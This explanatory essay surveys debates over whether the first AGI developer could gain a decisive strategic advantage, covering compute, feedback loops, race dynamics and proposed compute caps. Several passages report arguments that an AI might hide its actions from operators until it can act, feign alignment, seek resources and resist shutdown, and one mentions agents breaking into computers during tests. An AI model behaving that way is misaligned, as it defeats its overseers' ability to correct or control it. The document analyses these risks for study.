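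Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) how AI could provide general capability without any single general system. Companies develop AI to provide services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. As they automate more of that development, they can add services faster, including services that create other services. Eventually people could use the whole collection for almost any task, although no single system in it could do everything or pursued aims of its own. General capability would grow as services were added, and nobody could say which one had turned the collection into AGI.

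Developers have mostly departed from Drexler's picture by training one large model and selling it for every purpose. His picture still fits part of what they built, since a model that downloads a chess engine gets some of its range from other people's programs. It is more convincing as an argument against a dividing line than against a lasting lead, because one company could own most of the catalogue, much as a few companies now run most of the world's cloud computing.

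### A race without a finishing line

In an October 2026 column in Mint, the director of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argues that AI is not a race because it has no definite finishing line, no big reward for crossing first, and no rule that denies later finishers the same reward. The director writes that few people can define AGI and that most users will be satisfied with one of the lesser models, and compares AI to a highway, where some drivers may race each other but the other motorists still get where they are going.

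The column cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the companies behind innovations such as railways and airlines kept only 2% of the value they created. This is better evidence about profits than about power. A 2% share of an enormous sum may still be a large amount, and the figure doesn't show how rival countries shared the other 98%.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman argues in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that AI companies may be competing for a shrinking group of customers who need the very best model. He compares AI models with cars that keep getting faster. Racing drivers care whether the top speed is 400 or 500 miles an hour, but for everyone else even the difference between 100 and 500 is irrelevant. Furman also doubts that AI companies will become near-monopolies as Google and Facebook did. People had to be on Facebook because their friends were, but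 someone whose friends use ChatGPT can use Anthropic's Claude perfectly well and switch whenever they like.

Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work", because a system's value in these fields depends on how much better it is than the opponent's. He also mentions some cutting-edge research as a use for the best system. The shrinking group of customers for the best system might therefore consist of armies, intelligence services and AI laboratories, which are the users who matter in an argument about power and self-improvement. He may be right that most people will not care who is ahead, but the leader could still become dominant.

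### The exception for self-improvement

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They expect AI research to run into limits that better AI does not remove. Some data has to come from people or the physical world, computing power costs money, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas while neglecting better ones. But they accept that there might be "some discontinuities in impact" if progress did speed up without limit, even with slow adoption. They want early warning systems for such a speed-up. They add that definitions of AGI would not help with this, because a system could be AGI and nowhere near improving itself, or the other way round.

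Narayanan has since made this large concession more specific. His 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* presents the "normal technology" framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In a note that September, he predicted that even automating every task in most office jobs would not cause one, because people would still do the work between tasks that nobody can write down as an instruction. He drew the line at "full RSI", a closed loop of self-improvement without human involvement. He thinks people could lose control at that point, and he would rather regulate it than any threshold of computing power or superintelligence. So he does believe in a dividing line of sorts, though he doubts that crossing it would produce superintelligence.

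The AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", says this is the two camps' main disagreement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that today's judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

A self-improving AI might still fail to give its owner a lasting lead. For the lead to last, according to the Mint column, the gains would have to compound faster than they leaked to competitors, and escape diminishing returns. Rajan expects the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model to have a month or two before the others follow and perhaps overtake it. He grants that the model's capability would grow exponentially in the meantime but doesn't say how fast, and the size of the advantage depends on that rate.

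In November 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the "AI 2027" authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, cooperate and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They expect that before then, automating part of AI research will speed up progress only moderately, because other parts will hold the work back. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

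Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with "AI 2027" about how developers could build strong AGI. "AI 2027" expects it to come from the automation of AI research, more likely than not within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan think that developers cannot produce it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn through long contact with the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. Both sides expect continuous progress, though "AI 2027" expects it to be very fast, so smooth gains in capability would not settle the dispute.

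Most of the other shared points are about safety. Both sides say that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that today's systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own, and that independent auditors should examine the most capable models. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. But Kapoor and Narayanan would have little reason to worry about this if they were sure of the claim that AI companies cannot keep secrets.

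One of the joint forecasts already looks too cautious. Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Rajan reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics. Few people would make the same forecast now, even though the answers need checking and mathematics, unlike many sciences, needs no laboratory.

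### From "no agreed line" to "no decisive lead"

Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong case against AGI as a dividing line, but we can infer very little from it about whether one developer could gain a decisive lead. A state with much better AI than its rivals might defeat them even if nobody had settled what counts as AGI, just as the richest bidder at an auction can outbid everyone else even though nobody agrees on how much money makes a person rich. A clear line can also fail to produce a lasting lead. The atomic bomb was about as clear a line as any technology has had, yet the United States never came to dominate the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb four years later.

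Their case against a lasting lead depends on other premises, chiefly that know-how spreads quickly and effects come slowly. Together these are persuasive about the economy, since a country that starts six months late loses little if adoption takes thirty years. They are much less persuasive about conflict. The essay dismisses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but a footnote puts off the discussion of military AI.

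The view therefore also requires that no fast-acting use of AI could decide a contest between states within the months that a lead lasts. The Cipher Brief offers some support for this, arguing that armed forces need models they have tested and built into their equipment, and that the American military can take more than a year to certify one. The argument is plausible for missiles and aircraft but doubtful for hacking and espionage, where an agency could use a new model as soon as it had one.

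A lead will be temporary only if rivals also remain free to catch up. Rajan thinks no winner will dominate forever unless the leaders "literally disable or destroy their competitors", and he hopes that nobody intends to. But the dominance doctrine expects the leader to do exactly that. A leader may not even need force. If progress depends on computing power as much as Hanson's record suggests, a developer with several times as many chips as anyone else might publish all its methods and stay ahead, because rivals would lack the machines to use them.

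## The view that steady progress can still give one developer a decisive lead

Hanson, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to improve without sudden jumps, and they expect no developer to pull far ahead. Some people who also accept smooth progress think it could still leave one developer or country dominant, even if no dividing line separates AGI from narrower AI.

### A slightly weaker system comes first

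Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which he and Yudkowsky discuss passage by passage, makes the best-known case for smooth progress. It argues that developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. So people would probably already be alarmed by the time overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived.

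Christiano turned this into a forecast about the economy. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that it would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Annual growth would therefore pass through about 19% as it rose from under 3% to 100%. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be very fast by ordinary standards. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

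If Christiano is right, it seems the first developer of an overwhelming AI would face rivals whose AI was nearly as good and who could join forces against that developer.

Yudkowsky objects mainly to the second premise. He argues that an AI has good reason to lie low while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators, and good reason to act once it can hide everything. He also thinks regulation would keep many intermediate systems from having much effect. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months either way. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

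These are good reasons to doubt that economic growth would give much warning, though regulation would do little to delay hacking or AI research.

Christiano's premises also don't specify who owns the slightly weaker system. It might exist only in the laboratory that goes on to build the stronger one. Even if progress is smooth and the leader's AI changes little from month to month, it could still be much better than the AI of a rival a year behind.

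### Thirty years of progress in three

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument a claim he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI would gain the ability to take over the world, though he added that whoever had this ability might choose not to use it.

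Kokotajlo compares countries using the Elo chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

His examples are mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He writes that only a shortage of ammunition would limit planes in a dogfight against aircraft 30 years older. He also thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. No country ever got 30 years ahead of the other great powers, so none could conquer them all.

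If progress becomes ten times faster, 30 years' worth takes three years, and if it becomes a hundred times faster, it takes less than four months. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might then be decisive, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo argues that a project could get ahead of everyone else without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. It could use all the public research and keep slightly more discoveries of its own secret than any rival does. Suppose the world publishes a thousand discoveries, the leading project keeps another fifty secret and the runner-up keeps thirty. The leader can use 1,050 discoveries and the runner-up 1,030, although outsiders made nearly all of them.

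Hoarding technology works only if it stays secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, because spies would still be people infiltrating human institutions. For example, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but its first bomb still came four years after the American one. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. However, Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than one company. He was not especially confident about any of this.

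The leader would also have to stay in business without selling its best ideas. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year and that its parent company covered the losses. He thought a project could survive for about five years on such support.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The first company is a year ahead of the second, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This seems to be a mistake, because at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, which is Christiano's range, six months equal 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches Kokotajlo's 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast, so the scenario needs the upper part of that range.

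### Tanks without fuel

A commenter on the essay objected that the Germany of 1939 could not have conquered the world of 1910, because it depended on supplies that the Soviet Union sold it until 1941 and that Tsarist Russia could not have provided. The commenter added that the Europe of 1910 produced too little fuel and steel, of too low a quality, for a modern army, so Germany would have advanced only until its tanks ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its industry in a year or two, but he then conceded that the commenter might be right.

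The commenter also mentioned Afghanistan, which the United States invaded in 2001. Most of Afghanistan's serious weapons were left over from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had enormous technical superiority, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

An AI developer would not be travelling back in time, so it would keep its suppliers, and that part of the objection does not apply. But if its AI designed weapons 30 years ahead of their time, the developer would have to build them in today's factories and would face much the same problem as the German army in 1910. The objection is weaker for software, which runs on computers that already exist.

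### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument was wrong, for a reason none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, he first tidies up the argument:

1. When progress speeds up, the lead that a conqueror needs gets shorter in proportion.
2. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common enough that an AI project might start with one.
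3. The project has a reasonable chance of keeping that lead for the few years of the takeoff.

He still believed the first two claims, but in the third he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens if each project makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap is much shorter.

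Correcting the mistake removes most of the benefit the leader seemed to get from faster progress. Suppose a project is three years ahead but would need a 30-year lead to conquer its rivals. If everything speeds up tenfold, it needs a lead of only three years, but the same secret ideas now put it less than four months ahead. It still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

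A leader might still gain a decisive lead by making a large share of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He doesn't explain the figure. In the discussion below the review, he adds that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past, because leaks may not speed up as much as technology. But he also says that his corrected argument supports nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where many developers share in the progress. He does not replace the old 30% with a new probability.

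Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery", with much better technology than ordinary lobbyists have, rather than fighting it. This makes a company's victory easier to imagine, but the company would need to be far ahead in persuasion and political organisation, and we can learn little from progress in weapons about how long a lead that would take.

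### A lead that feeds itself

The corrected argument works only if the leader gets much of its progress from a source its rivals cannot share. Customers might be such a source. Kokotajlo mentions in his review that a company with more users collects more data, which could improve its product and attract still more users. Selling AI widely would then strengthen a lead, whereas his original essay treated sales as one way a leader's ideas spread to others.

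In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this possibility mathematically. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI keeps widening the gap in productivity and income until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage gives the leader the resources to dominate, but Sytsma leaves open whether those resources would bring military or political power.

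The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the gaps change as follows:

- The quality gap changes each year by βz − ax.
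- The deployment gap changes each year by ρx − bz.

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use. The follower closes the two gaps at rates a and b by copying and catching up.

The lead grows by itself if βρ is greater than ab. For example, if a and b are both 0.2, either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades, but if they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows for as long as these conditions last. This threshold is like the one in Fermi's reactor, and a country could cross it without any jump in what its AI can do.

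In Sytsma's model, know-how spreads the whole time, but the follower catches up only if it copies faster than the leader learns. This is a problem for the view that the spread of know-how prevents any lead from lasting.

### When the leader runs out of chips

A shortage of hardware can stop this loop, because a country without the chips and electricity to run more AI cannot use it more widely, however good it is. The lead then grows only if the leader turns its extra income into extra hardware quickly enough. Sytsma calls the strength of this reinvestment μ. If c is the rate at which a gap in hardware closes, and other investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the lead grows when βμ is greater than a(c − μ).

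Sytsma considers values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1. The lowest is roughly the share of world output spent on cloud computing in late 2025, and the highest corresponds roughly to a wartime mobilisation. If a and c are both 0.2 again and β is 1, its highest value in the model, the lead grows only if μ is above about 0.033, roughly ten times the lowest value. Under these assumptions, reinvestment at 2025 spending levels would be much too weak to keep the loop going. It might be strong enough if spending on AI reached several per cent of national income. Sytsma cites Aschenbrenner's prediction that spending will reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be a few per cent of output for a large economy.

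These thresholds depend on how much AI learns from use, and nobody has measured that for AGI. Sytsma says β and ρ have no empirical precedent, so he lets both vary from 0 to 1. His estimates of how fast gaps close are better founded because they are based on the spread of smartphones, the obsolescence of research and the time it takes to build chip factories, though AGI may not behave like any of these.

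### What 4,000 simulations can tell us

Because many of the model's inputs are unknown, Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the model was unstable, so a lead would in theory keep growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call decisive.

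Sytsma warns against treating these shares as forecasts. They depend heavily on the ranges he chose for his parameters. One parameter determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks by itself or reinforces itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. He draws its value uniformly at random from −0.3 to 0.5, and the lead reinforces itself whenever the value is above zero. He therefore assumes something like an intelligence explosion in about five of every eight runs.

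Such runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs that should have lacked self-reinforcement, only 82 produced a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of them. The loop between use and quality produced the gap alone in the other two, because a leader that uses AI ever more widely usually runs short of hardware. So in the model, a country could become dominant without an intelligence explosion, but in most of the cases Sytsma tried, it did not get very far ahead.

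Sytsma varied the head start from three months to two years, and its length had no real effect on whether the lead kept growing. This is because the feedback in the equations is equally strong whatever the size of the lead. A longer head start did make the final gap larger. Where investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%. If the equations are roughly right, the length of a lead matters less than whether having it helps a developer get further ahead.

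### Assumptions that favour the leader

Several of Sytsma's assumptions make a runaway lead more likely. In his main model, AGI can replace human workers perfectly, so a country never runs short of people to work alongside its machines. He shows that a runaway lead is still possible if AGI is an imperfect substitute, but while human work matters, extra AI adds less to income and the feedback is weaker. He also assumes that the strength of each feedback never changes. He notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, the gap would become very large but would eventually stop growing.

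The model leaves out ordinary trade and the formation of alliances. It also assumes that every AI does what its operators intend, which takes step 4 for granted, that the winner can direct the system it has built. The leader in Sytsma's model is a bloc or a country, and a company in the leading country would still have to pay taxes and obey the law unless it had captured the government in the way Kokotajlo imagines.

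Followers might also try to break the loop deliberately. Sytsma tests two policies that the follower can adopt once the leader is five times as rich. The first restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to expand. When there was no intelligence explosion, this prevented about two-thirds of the hundredfold gaps at medium strength and 93% at full strength. When there was one, it prevented only 12% even at full strength, or about 25% if the follower acted earlier. The second policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented fewer than a fifth of the gaps at best.

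These results assume that the follower can impose the restrictions. A country with a fifth of its rival's income could do so only if it or its allies made something that the rival could not replace. Under American controls on chips for China, by contrast, the leader restricts the follower.

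## The view that whoever wins the race could not control what it built

In Sytsma's simulations, every AI does what its operators intend. Many people accept much of the reasoning about a dividing line and a decisive lead but reject this assumption, which is step 4 of the argument for a race. Amadori and colleagues identify it as the main disagreement between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine. Proponents of both expect AI to advance quickly and become enormously powerful. Proponents of the extinction doctrine predict that nobody will be able to control it, so humanity will either die out or permanently lose its say over the future.

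One of the fullest versions of this view comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks there is an important boundary ahead and that no developer would win anything by crossing it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at the level of top experts. He suggests reading the letters A, G and I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks that so far only humans have combined all three at a high level, and that an AI that did so could replace people entirely instead of helping them.

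Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties. A system that lacks one of them can remain a tool, because people still have to supply what is missing. They decide where to apply a narrow system's results and whether to act on a passive system's advice, and they can outthink a weak system. He thinks tools can still be dangerous. He compares them to a chainsaw, and AGI to a pet tiger, and he expects systems with two of the properties to need a lot of management.

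AlphaFold is an easy case. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence, it returns a predicted shape, and then it stops. It is extremely good at this task but has almost no generality or autonomy. Somebody could use its predictions to help design a poison, but the person would have to do the designing.

A chatbot is much more general. In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an account of an interview with him, Aguirre describes today's systems as mostly tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". Even a chatbot as good as an expert in every field would lack autonomy as long as a person read its answers and decided what to do with them.

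Now suppose a company connects the same chatbot to a web browser, lets it run programs, and tells it to maintain a large website for a month. A short program feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. Nobody has changed the model, but it is now an agent that takes thousands of steps without anyone checking them. If it works at expert level, it has all three properties. In 2026, agents from two developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

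Aguirre's account separates AlphaFold from the agent well, but it is harder to apply to the chatbot, whose autonomy depends on what people connect it to. *Position* (2023), the paper behind Google DeepMind's grading scheme, leaves autonomy out of the grades and treats it as a matter of how people deploy AI. Aguirre deals with the problem by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. But adding the loop is easy, so on this rule any expert-level chatbot is already in the danger zone. He admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor planners, or to avoid questions about what to do.

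### Why the owner would lose control

Aguirre's chapter on the race in Keep the Future Human says the race rests on an unstated assumption that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. He expects AGI to absorb power instead of granting it. In a shorter version of the essay, Aguirre (2025) writes that "this is not a race that can be won".

One of his reasons is that developers train how an AI behaves but don't know how to make it care about what they want. An AI that only acts as if it cares may behave perfectly until it can get away with misbehaving. It would also have a motive to misbehave, because resources and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal.

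Another reason is that a superintelligence would work too fast for a person to oversee. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. In an eight-hour day, each employee would get through 800 hours of work, or about five months' worth. The chief executive could not follow what the company was doing, let alone correct it. Aguirre also compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not check whether the company was doing it.

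People might also give up control voluntarily. A general whose enemy uses AI to make faster decisions does not have time to study every recommendation from their own AI. If the advice keeps proving good, the general will end up approving all of it. This could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

These arguments are much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. Aguirre concedes that AI at the level of a typical professional, or even an expert, might be manageable, since the world already copes with many clever people. He thinks AI would not stay at that level for long, because competition would push developers to improve it and AGI could improve itself. So his case against the prize depends on the winner being unable or unwilling to stop there.

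Aguirre also goes too far when he writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He relies on Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems. In his summary, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has ways to vary. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking every molecule of air, because it has to control only the temperature. The comparison is limited, because a superintelligence might actively resist control. Aguirre accepts in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than proper mathematics, and that an AI built in a completely different way might be provably safe.

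### Amodei's plan for democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, expand quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

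Amodei hopes the democracies could then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that this could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He also wants democracies to be strong enough that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage them. It is reasonable to care who gets powerful AI first if somebody is going to build it anyway.

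Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, criticizes the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He reports that Amodei and RAND call it the "entente" strategy, while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that it is against American interests regardless of ethics or politics, because if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines".

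In a later comment, Tegmark responds to the objection that China would carry on if America stopped. He argues that each government has a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home, even without a treaty, because a company that built it would be taking power away from Washington or the Communist Party. Once both governments had banned it, they would have a common interest in stopping everyone else.

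Tegmark's criticism succeeds if nobody can control AGI, but Amodei's plan needs only an AI that is much more capable than the rivals' AI and still obeys. As AI improves, it may become able to overpower a rival state either before or after its owner loses control of it. If it can do so while its owner still controls it, the plan might work for a period, provided the coalition can recognise that period and stop improving its AI in time. Nobody knows which will come first, and a coalition that was racing would find it hard to stop.

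Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more extreme claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and "anyone" includes democracies and careful companies. They think it would not matter who built such a system, because nobody knows how to give it the aims its builder wants.

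Who builds superintelligence first is irrelevant only if every developer's chance of keeping control of it is close to zero. If a careful developer had a 50% chance and a careless one had 5%, it would matter a great deal which came first, though even the careful one would be taking a 50% risk with everyone's lives.

### The Manhattan Trap

In late 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Soon afterwards, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that make such a race attractive also make it self-defeating. They assume two of the racers' premises and work out what follows, without taking a position on how hard it would be to control superintelligence.

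1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to increase military power too quickly for rivals to keep up, and overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. States know this, and act rationally to ensure their own survival. A government that did not know it would have no reason to race.

A race would then risk war before anyone won it. If China believed that an American project would soon put it at America's mercy, it would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps using hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Premise 2 implies that China would understand what was coming, and America would struggle to hide the project because it would need huge data centres and power supplies. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and America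 would have no time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would be more tempted to attack if its spies could not steal the AI and end America's lead that way.

Even if America avoided a war, it might lose control of the AI it built. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat America's own. The rapid improvement that premise 1 requires would leave the AI's makers very little time to work out how to control it.

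If the winners did control what they built, they would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too. Katzke and Futerman think that whoever was in charge, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because a democracy that won the race could be overthrown from within even if its AI were perfectly obedient.

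In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author similarly argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

### How much trust would be enough?

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to print these last two numbers the wrong way round, since only this order fits their explanation.)

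These numbers let us work out how much trust a state needs. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better however much they trusted each other, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. A government that was confident of controlling its AI would probably value winning alone at well above 2 points.

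Another of their examples shows how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If America considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. By the same reasoning, if an agreement cut the chance that China would build it to 5%, America would do better not to build it.

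Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. This is doubtful, since companies may approach superintelligence by training the same models they sell to offices. They also dismiss the slow route to dominance that Sytsma models, arguing in a footnote that advances would spread and that the losing side would see defeat coming in time to interfere. Sytsma's model casts some doubt on the first reason, because a lead can grow in it even while know-how spreads. The second reason is more convincing, but such interference would make even a slow race dangerous.

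### A legal limit where there is no natural line

Autonomy, generality and intelligence are all matters of degree, so Aguirre's three properties mark out a region and not a line. For example, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 23 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. As it improves, it gradually needs less supervision rather than suddenly becoming autonomous. Aguirre accepts that his categories are points on continuous scales, but this lets each developer persuade itself that one more small step is safe.

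A law can set a limit even where there is no natural dividing line. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, but a speed limit of 70 is still useful, because the police can measure speed and it is closely related to danger. The limit also does not have to be the exact speed at which a car would leave the road. Similarly, people who want to avoid losing control of AI do not need to know where that would happen, as long as they stop well short of it.

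Aguirre proposes that governments limit computation, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Producing any AI system's output could take at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including training, and the system could run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The total limit is about 50 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that make advanced chips. The chips could require regular permission from a regulator to keep working, much as Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely.

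These limits are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. For AGI below them, Aguirre would make developers liable for any harm caused by a system with all three properties, even if they had been careful. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. Somebody would have to judge each case rather than check a number against a fixed limit.

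Computation is a much less reliable guide to danger than speed is. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. His limit would therefore allow one system to process text as fast as 10,000 to 100,000 people. But he estimates that o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve ARC puzzles as fast as a competent person, because it used so much computation on each one. The same limit would allow only one puzzle-solver working at human speed.

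The limit would also become outdated as developers learned to get the same results with less computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given standard of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take only about 10²⁵ in five years, or half of what GPT-4 needed. He admits that a fixed limit would then not be useful for long, and wants an international agency to be able to lower it.

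No police force could make the United States or China obey a limit on computation, whereas drivers obey speed limits partly because they cannot overpower the police. Aguirre would have the United States first pause its own training runs above the limit, and it could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. The pause would therefore last only as long as the United States trusted China to hold back too.

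## Do AI capabilities jump, and could anyone tell when AGI arrived?

A limit on computation protects people only if AI doesn't jump from harmless to dangerous while still below the limit. The case for racing depends on a sudden jump in capabilities at the line to AGI, which would make the developer that crossed it much more likely to leave its rivals behind. Both arguments therefore depend on how often capabilities jump, and we can make a first estimate from the history of technology.

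### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. AI Impacts searched for inventions that might have caused jumps and examined 38 trends they might have affected. It called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly departed from the past trend. Ten events met both conditions, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it deliberately picked trends that looked likely to jump. Even so, a trend had on average only one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, which mostly supports Hanson's view that most progress comes from small advances.

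In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) looks for the causes of the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, followed an enormous investment, and worked only above a critical mass.

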